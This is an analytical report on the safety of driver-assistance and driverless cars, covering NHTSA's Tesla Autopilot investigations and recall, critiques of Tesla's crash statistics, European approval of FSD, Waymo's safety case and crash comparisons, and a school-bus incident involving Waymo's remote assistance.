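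The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crashes on inattentive drivers and on a design that allowed their inattention. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. The NTSB cannot order manufacturers to make these changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall.

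### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
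| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Earlier version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully engaged, or cause unclear | 377 | 15 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the crashes in the total, including more than half of the fatal ones, so the total is not a count of crashes that Autopilot caused. The strongest evidence concerns the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those. In a separate set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

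These drivers had satisfied Tesla's monitoring. It had therefore measured whether they responded to the car, not whether they were watching the road.

The accidental switch-offs show another weakness of the steering wheel as a sensor. Drivers had to apply some force to the wheel to prove they were there, but too much force turned off Autosteer and left the cruise control running. If the driver did not notice, nobody was steering the car. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

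Other manufacturers' systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in many conditions. The agency's analysis is good evidence that many Autopilot crashes happened because the driver was not watching and the car did not make them watch. It cannot show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because the agency studied only crashes.

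### The recall and the query into whether it worked

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 and delivered the remedy as a software update. The update made the alerts larger and added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

On the day NHTSA closed the original investigation, it opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update that resembled the earlier ones, and notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in and that the driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency's own tests found no difference in when the warnings began, so making them bigger does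 not help a driver in the seconds before they appear.

The 20 crashes occurred in a little over four months, or about five a month, whereas NHTSA had counted 216 in the same three categories in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The update may have helped, but reports of recent crashes were probably incomplete, and not every car had the new software for the whole period. Without the distance driven on Autopilot before and after the update, neither side can use these counts to establish whether the remedy worked.

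By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate of almost 99% does not measure how many drivers pay attention. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the query was still open, more than two years after it began.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 the driver of a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Autopilot was on, but his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides its control of speed. The car went past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

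In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Reuters reported that Tesla has appealed against the $243 million verdict.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, since he was pressing the accelerator and looking for his phone. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the company makes a similar case to regulators, saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. The argument has force, because the driver knew he was not looking at the road, but the jury could hold him mainly responsible and still find the design at fault because Tesla should have done more to prevent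 a predictable mistake. No court divided the responsibility like this in the Uber case.

### Testing Tesla's crash rates

Tesla also argues that its systems prevent crashes. Drive Tesla's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that cars using FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver, according to Electrek, is one every 660,000 miles. By these figures, cars using FSD travel about eight times as far between major collisions.

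The first problem is that Tesla's comparison used two different definitions of a crash. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with federal data on crashes that required a tow. Many crashes that require a tow are not severe enough to set off an airbag. This error alone exaggerated the benefit by a factor of three, and correcting it would reduce an earlier claim of "10 times safer" to about three times.

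Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for American cars overall, according to Head Topics' *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire*, a summary of the Reuters investigation. Newer cars of every make have more crash-avoidance equipment, so some of Tesla's advantage would remain even if owners never turned FSD on.

Differences in road type can make driver assistance appear to reduce crashes even when it has no effect. Suppose a car crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not its driver assistance is on. If 80% of the miles driven with the system on are on motorways, the car will crash once every 2.5 million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on motorways, the car will crash once every 1.3 million miles. The crash rate is about half as high with the system on, but only because more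 of those miles are on motorways.

Tesla has since published more informative figures, broken down by road type. EVwire reports that in North America in 2025, major collisions were less frequent with FSD by 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on main roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. If the comparison is with manually driven Teslas, as it appears to be, it removes much of the distortion from vehicle age and road type. The figures imply that driving without FSD has 1.7 to 3.2 times as many major collisions, a much smaller advantage for FSD than eightfold.

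Even these figures depend on when drivers choose to use FSD. If someone turns it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. Head Topics reports that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes police record.

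At least one limitation of the data works against Tesla. The company points out that many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so official data can make ordinary drivers look safer than they are. A car with FSD and an attentive driver may well be safer than the same car without FSD. But the crash rate measures the software and the driver together, and it is lower because drivers prevent some collisions. It therefore cannot support Musk's proposal to let drivers text.

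### Do attention reminders work?

In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published a field study of how drivers respond to the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

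The drivers soon learned to respond before a warning escalated. Over the weeks, however, they also spent more time looking away or with both hands off the wheel in the periods around the reminders. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road, and a quick nudge of the wheel was enough to meet the car's check for attention. The study was small and did not measure crashes, but its results are consistent with NHTSA's finding that drivers who crashed had met the monitoring criteria.

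When a driver looked down in road tests by the American Automobile Association, camera-based systems gave a warning about 50 seconds earlier, on average, than systems that relied on the steering wheel. A car at 65 mph travels almost a mile in that time. A driver could still learn to glance up just often enough to avoid an alert from a camera-based system.

### Hands-free driving in other cars

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on roads the manufacturer has approved, mostly divided highways. A camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. Both systems therefore have the two protections the NTSB recommended in 2017, a limit on where they can be used and a better way of sensing attention.

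They have not eliminated the problem. In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. NHTSA found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to some stationary objects at speeds of 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false detections. As in Uber's test car, the engineers had reduced unnecessary braking by relying on the driver to handle hazards the system might ignore. A driver who did not know about this limit had no reason to be especially alert for a stopped car.

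In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 driver assistance systems, including how they monitor drivers and what happens when a driver ignores the alerts. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD were all rated poor, so a driver-monitoring camera does not by itself make a system's safeguards adequate.

### American investigations of Full Self-Driving

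NHTSA began investigating FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it expanded the inquiry to about 3.2 million cars and moved it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency found evidence that the software can fail to detect when fog, glare or dust has impaired its cameras. It also found evidence that some drivers got no warning in time, which left them to judge for themselves how well the cameras were working.

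A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and NHTSA had received 62 complaints by that December, Ott reports. Many drivers who had accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Some other inquiries ended in Tesla's favour. In July 2026 NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking in 695,000 cars because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

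Crashes at emergency scenes prompted the first investigation in 2021 and may still be happening. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If his account is right, the driver monitoring failed to handle an inattentive driver, which is its purpose.

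Outsiders have little data to check such cases. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the three crashes described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* in partly redacted federal records. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for NHTSA's visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

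### UN Regulation 171 and approval in Europe

The United States has no federal standard for monitoring drivers who use Level 2 systems. Countries that apply UN Regulation 171, including those in the European Union, have had one since September 2024. The regulation requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver looks away for more than five seconds, the car must warn them. If they do not respond, it must escalate the warning and eventually bring itself to a controlled stop. A driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention cannot use the system for the rest of the journey. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse and must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers.

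The original regulation required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a later amendment allowed hands-free driving on motorways. The regulation's five-second limit is far stricter than Tesla's old steering-wheel checks, but it would not prevent every crash of the kind NHTSA studied. In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes with timing data, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared could have hit it before the first warning.

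FSD goes beyond what the regulation covers, so Tesla sought an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted it on 10 April 2026, and other member states can choose to recognise that decision. Later that month, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a single national approval could open European cities and rural roads to hands-off driving.

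As evidence, Tesla's *Article 39* web page reports that the company's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At the rate Tesla gives for average American drivers, one would expect only about 1.2 major collisions over that distance, with a 30% chance of none. The drivers were also testing the system for Tesla and may have been more watchful than a customer on a familiar commute. The result therefore provides little evidence about the inattentive drivers who are the main concern.

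European governments have obtained changes that Tesla had not made in the United States. Germany's transport ministry backed approval in October 2026 but criticised the system's name as misleading, and in Europe it is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved reducing how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h street, this lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h, which gives the software and the driver more time to react.

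Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Italy has since become the twelfth European country to permit the system. Cook also mentions Belgian tests in which the system drove too fast through 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally. France has raised concerns about speeding, driver attention and complicated city streets, and Sweden has asked for more safety analysis. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said on 1 December 2026 that member states might vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

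## Waymo's safety case and crash record

Tesla's crash figures measure its software together with the driver who supervises it, whereas a Waymo taxi has no driver in the car to correct the software's mistakes. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars use an SAE Level 4 automated driving system, and by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American cities and their surroundings.

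Before Waymo releases new software, it uses tests, simulations and engineering reviews to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, it compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The crash record can confirm the earlier argument, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### The top claim and three kinds of hazard

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is that Waymo's taxi service achieves "absence of unreasonable risk". In the industry standards the paper cites, a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. The claim therefore allows for some crashes. It covers the whole service, including the driving software, dispatchers, roadside help and remote assistance.

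| Kind of hazard | Where the harm comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | The design of the vehicle and its sensors | The placement of a sensor leaves a blind spot |
| Behavioural | The way the car drives | The car gets too close to other road users |
| In-service operational | Other parts of running the service | A malicious person gets into the car |

Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each kind of hazard. A criterion is a condition that must hold for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a validation target is the value that the evidence must reach. For driving behaviour, the criteria together must cover minor and severe harm, conflicts started by the car and by others, and normal and degraded operation. They must also cover obeying traffic rules and avoiding conflicts and collisions.

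Some criteria apply to single events and others to overall rates. Waymo needs both because a low average collision rate could hide a fleet's poor handling of one type of crossing, and a single bad event would not show how common that fault was.

Favarò and colleagues describe their work as a methods paper, not a results paper. Like Uber's 2019 framework, it does not include the evidence itself.

### The decision to release software

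*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before each release. They fall roughly into three groups.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance, collision risk, blocked or stranded cars, obeying road rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, high-severity situations |
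| Known problems | Severity of software bugs, management of open risks, monitoring of cars in service |

Waymo predicts collision risk, for example, by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. It then compares the predicted collision rate at each severity level with a human benchmark, and checks whether a new release does worse than earlier ones.

The expert responsible for each method reports its results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. It can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage, a gradual rollout or a ban on driving in dense fog. No single criterion automatically overrides the others, but single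 events have blocked or restricted deployments.

This flexibility is reasonable, since nobody has a reliable way to combine such different risks into one number. But the paper gives no targets, so an outsider cannot tell how bad a result would have to be for Waymo to refuse a release. Different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This helps against confirmation bias, but they all work for the company that wants to release the software.

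### An attentive driver as the reference

Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the test programme. The model of a human driver needs a response time, but a fixed delay would not suit every situation because it is often unclear when the danger begins. If a car in the next lane drifts, slows and then cuts in, the response time could be measured from any of these moments. Waymo's researchers measure it from when another road user's behaviour first conflicts with what a driver would expect. The driver then needs time to revise that expectation, and takes longer if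 the evidence builds up gradually. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of people in real crashes and near misses.

Small differences in the reference driver's response time can change the result of the comparison. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph has to stop within 30 metres and can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who responds after 1 second stops with almost 4 metres to spare. One who responds after 1.5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 14 mph. If the slower driver were the benchmark, the Waymo system could match it and still have a collision.

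For each scenario, Waymo records whether its system does better or worse than the model at avoiding a collision and at limiting injuries. It then scores similar scenarios as a group, and each group has its own pass mark. A system can therefore do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass.

These tests cover conflicts that other road users start, so a good result shows that the system responds well to other people's mistakes, but not how often it makes its own. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other vehicle. These simulations suggest that the system could prevent many fatal crashes caused by human error, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

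Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Its crash statistics compare its vehicles with ordinary drivers instead.

### What the auditors checked

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, finds evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. They used a best-practice document from AVSC, an industry consortium, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. For the remote assistance programme, they compared Waymo's practices with another AVSC document and spent several days observing operations.

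Both audits found that Waymo met the standards, but they examined its processes. Suppose Waymo had set a target that its cars fail to give way at no more than one crossing in 10,000. Auditors could confirm that the right people had approved the target and that a test report showed the software meeting it, without having to judge whether the target was strict enough or repeat the test. The announcement includes no targets or driving results.

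Checking a process is still useful. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's supervisors rarely looked at recordings of test-car operators, and auditors who interviewed staff and visited the site might well have discovered this.

### The crash comparisons

The largest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's own researchers published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reports that, compared with the human benchmark, injury crash rates were 92% lower for pedestrians, 82% lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% lower at intersections.

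eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. The Verge reported that this figure depended on only two cases, and that Waymo wanted more miles of driving before drawing conclusions. A rough 95% confidence interval based on those two cases runs from a reduction of about 45% to 98%.

Waymo has since published figures for all 271.3 million miles. The table converts Waymo's rates and percentages into approximate numbers of crashes. The intervals are rough and allow for random variation in Waymo's crash counts, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

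| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The injury figures include people outside the Waymo car, and all three outcomes include crashes that other drivers caused. A crash counts as serious if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo cannot get the report in time, it lists the severity as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes may rise.

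The human benchmarks come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. The benchmarks also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

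### Calculating the crash-rate ratio

For crashes with any reported injury, the calculation is:

Waymo's rate = 183 / 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles

Ratio = 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.18

Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark includes an upward adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower.

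Leaving out San Francisco lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes to about 73%. Waymo drove 30% of its miles in the Bay Area, but about 54% of the expected injury crashes are there, because the adjusted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on few miles.

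The city figures from IIHS and Waymo are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain the San Francisco result. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than ordinary drivers do on these roads.

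### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are too rare for a similar conclusion. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−rm). To support parity with human drivers at 95% confidence, a fleet must drive so far without a fatal crash that one with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing so:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / r

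American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. Using a round benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. It would need about 474 million miles if it had one fatal crash, and about 630 million if it had two.

Even a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The 300 million figure is only a guide, because the right benchmark for Waymo would have to reflect its city streets and count vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than deaths.

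Waymo has driven less than this distance, so it would have too little data on deaths even if none of its crashes had been fatal. The company accepts that it does not yet have a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them as a separate category. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars have driven only on urban roads that the company mapped in advance, so the record also provides little evidence about safety on rural roads.

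### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo employees wrote the safety papers and much of the crash research. The company says that independent researchers have reviewed its methods for scientific journals, and that anyone can reproduce the results from its published data and the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The IIHS study supports this. But Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies do not disclose theirs. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

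Another objection is that the average driver is too low a benchmark, because human crash rates include drunk drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes current road safety. It also cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This largely answers the objection about old cars, but it does not show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

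Empty cars could also distort the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California, when nobody inside could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer, but it does not remove the effect of empty cars from the injury figures.

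Pooling different software versions is a more serious weakness. About 50 million of the miles came from the latest quarter. If a faulty release had doubled the injury-crash rate during that quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Waymo says dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it reviews every release separately.

Waymo's earlier figures are somewhat reassuring. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which also implies that its vehicles had about three. The count therefore seems to have barely changed over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 21 such crashes. The missing police reports make this check less certain.

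Crash statistics also omit dangerous or disruptive driving that does not cause a collision, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams, according to Infobae. Waymo's release criteria cover road rules and blocked traffic, but the company has not published its targets for either. Its argument is therefore much stronger on injuries than on whether its cars obey the law.

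### What UL 4600 and the UN rules require

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for a given application in a given environment, so evidence from Phoenix would not be enough for a city with heavy snow. The case must also cover hazards outside driving, such as charging, towing and maintenance. Favarò and colleagues (2023) explain that the standard defines "acceptable" by the level of risk set in the safety case itself, so two developers could both follow UL 4600 while accepting different levels of risk. Under the standard, an independent assessor should judge the argument and evidence, but Waymo's announcement of its audits does not mention UL 4600.

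On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, listed as Regulation 185 in the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to use a safety case and a safety management system to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's Japanese co-chair said during the drafting that the rules relied more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks.

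This approach suits a technology that encounters too many situations for a fixed test to cover, but regulators then have the difficult job of deciding whether the developer chose demanding criteria and whether the evidence shows that the system meets them. If regulators checked only the paperwork, their reviews would have the same main limitation as Waymo's audits.

ERTICO (2026), a partnership for transport technology, said the regulation would enter into force in late July 2026. That would be unusually quick, since Regulation 171 on driver assistance took about six months. The United States does not apply UN Regulations of this type, so the new one does not bind Waymo's American service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel Global Technical Regulation that contains similar duties and calls for simulation, track tests and real-world tests. American regulators would have to write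 that regulation into national rules before it applied to Waymo.

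## Waymo's remote assistants, school buses and road works

When a Waymo taxi's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a human remote assistant. In January 2026, an assistant gave a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had already recorded about 20 violations in which Waymo cars passed school buses. That spring, Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo changed its software after both problems, but similar events followed.

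### The agent's task

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not monitor cars continuously. The driving software sends an agent a specific question and can use or reject the answer, and it steers and brakes the car throughout.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An American team responds to crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that, according to Waymo, they have never done this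 outside training.

Waymo tests its agents for drugs, checks their driving and criminal records, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks are sensible, but they do not measure how often a trained agent misreads a scene.

### What the staffing ratio leaves out

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The ratio does not measure how many of the cars are on the road at once, how often they send questions, how long an answer takes or how many answers are wrong.

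The number of agents, 70, isn't enough to work out how many questions they answer per ride. Waymo's cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If each question takes an agent 30 seconds, the 70 agents would handle 4,200 questions an hour, almost two per ride, by spending half their time answering, but only 84, or one for every 28 rides, by spending 1% of it.

An average also hides peaks in demand. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit San Francisco, and a photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) shows a Waymo car stopped in the road. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions robotaxis shutting down during the power cut. These reports do not establish how many cars had stopped to wait for an agent. However, a power cut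 can turn off traffic lights across a large area, so many cars may need help at the same time.

If 300 cars send a question at the same moment, the last ones wait about two minutes before anyone looks at it, even if all 70 agents are free. A car that reaches another dark junction has to queue again. The waiting cars may block other traffic, including ambulances. A company therefore has to plan its staffing for the worst hour, and its cars need a safe place to wait when no answer comes.

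According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora has a safety requirement that a missing answer from a remote assistant should not affect the safety of its driverless trucks, and a truck would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. However, a taxi in the middle of a city junction may have nowhere to pull over.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of automated vehicles how they use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises their answers. All seven refused to disclose how often remote agents help their vehicles. Only Waymo had agents abroad, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The average one-way communication delay between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.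 No federal standard limits this delay or sets qualifications for agents.

The most serious finding is that Waymo refused to disclose how often its remote assistants help its vehicles. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the assistants make mistakes or judge whether Waymo has enough assistants.

The concern about delay is weaker, because someone answering a question about a stationary scene doesn't need as current a picture as someone steering by video. Markey's staff cite research on remote driving, in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could be dangerous. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad, a small difference compared with the time an agent needs to understand a picture.

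A local licence matters more, because some questions depend on American traffic law. But the agent who made the mistake in Austin was working in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented it.

Aurora gave more detail about how it manages its agents' work. It records every session, looks for the causes of agents' errors in its own tools and procedures, and lets tired agents take time off. Its agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, which seems long for a job that depends on careful attention. Like the others, Aurora did not disclose how often its vehicles send requests for help.

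On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing legislation to regulate it.

### Whether advice amounts to driving

Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its agents provide guidance and do not drive the cars remotely. It called the agent's answer just one additional input for the software. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. In his view, an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without touching a control. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as SAE Level 2 for the seconds when it relies on an agent, and as Level 4 again afterwards.

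Koopman is right that an agent's answer can determine what the car does next, but the comparison with a pedal goes too far, since an agent cannot make the car move at will and the software still avoids obstacles. The label matters in law because it could affect who needs an American licence and who is responsible for a violation. For safety, a more useful question is how often the car and the agent together make a dangerous decision, which Koopman also treats as the main question.

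### The Austin school bus on 12 January 2026

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the fullest public account of a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction with no divider, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop.

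An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

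Developers in the medical cases relied on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but in Austin the software had stopped the car correctly and a human agent's answer of "No" set it moving again. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer, but its account points to several possible weaknesses.

The question combined two facts, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent might also have answered "No" because something hid the signals. A clearer prompt would include a separate question about whether the agent could see red lights or a stop arm, and a "cannot tell" option that kept the car waiting. A wrong "No" is the more dangerous error because it sends the car past children who may be about to cross, whereas a wrong "Yes" only delays the car briefly.

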